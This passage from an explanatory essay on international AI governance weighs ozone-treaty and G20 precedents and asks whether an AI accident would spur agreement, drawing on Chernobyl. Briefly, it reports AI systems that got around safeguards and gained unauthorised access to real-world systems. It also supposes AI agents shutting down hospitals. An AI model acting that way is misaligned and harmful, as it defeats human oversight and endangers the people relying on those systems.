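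The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it, and every UN member has since joined. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and later created a fund to help poorer ones comply. An AI treaty could similarly offer shared computing power. However, the United States supported the ozone treaty from the start, and its largest manufacturer of the harmful chemicals expected to sell substitutes, whereas no company has a safe substitute for frontier AI.

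The G20, a group of large economies, could be a compromise because it includes the United States, China and most of the markets a coalition would need. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, thinks the G7 and G20 allow more focused discussion than the UN, according to InfoCom. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so the United States could block even a recommendation.

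A universal treaty is the least likely starting point, because it needs agreement from nearly every country, including the United States and China. A coalition could begin sooner but would struggle to influence Chinese and military laboratories. Slowing the most dangerous training runs would eventually require the United States and China to agree, and other countries can help most by making it easier for them to agree and harder to refuse.

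### Whether a serious accident would change minds

After a disaster, governments can quickly change positions that looked fixed. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and within five months states had adopted one treaty on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into agreeing the following June to set up a direct line between their capitals.

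Smaller accidents may already have had some effect in AI. The September signatories mentioned AI systems that had got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. That month Trump told the UN that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". By November he was promising "joint guardrails" with China. He was then under pressure over computer outages in the United States and had replaced the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The outages may not explain the change, though, because he also wanted good relations with Xi and still opposes strong regulation.

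Waiting for a worse accident is a poor plan because nobody can choose how bad it will be. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an accident serious enough to produce an agreement and a 2% chance of one so serious that nobody can recover. There is then a 17% chance that the irrecoverable accident comes first, and governments would wait about eight years on average for the first of the two.

A recoverable accident could also make governments less willing to agree to an agency. If AI agents from an American laboratory shut down Chinese hospitals, China might treat this as an attack. If investigators could not find the source, each country might blame the other. A frightened government could take over its own developers and race harder, believing that only its own military could control the technology.

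Even Chernobyl did not produce strong international rules. The treaties of 1986 dealt with warnings and assistance. States did not agree on a general treaty on nuclear power station safety until 1994, and they enforce it only by reviewing one another's reports. In VOA's report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says he expects fatal mistakes with military AI to continue until a catastrophe forces a change, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

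After Chernobyl, states could act within months partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting accidents and providing emergency help. Governments could prepare for an AI accident in the same way by deciding now which incidents to report and who may examine a developer's records. They could also draft an emergency agreement to pause the largest training runs and build the equipment to verify compliance. If an accident then changed the American or Chinese government's position, negotiators would have a tested plan to adopt while concern was still high.
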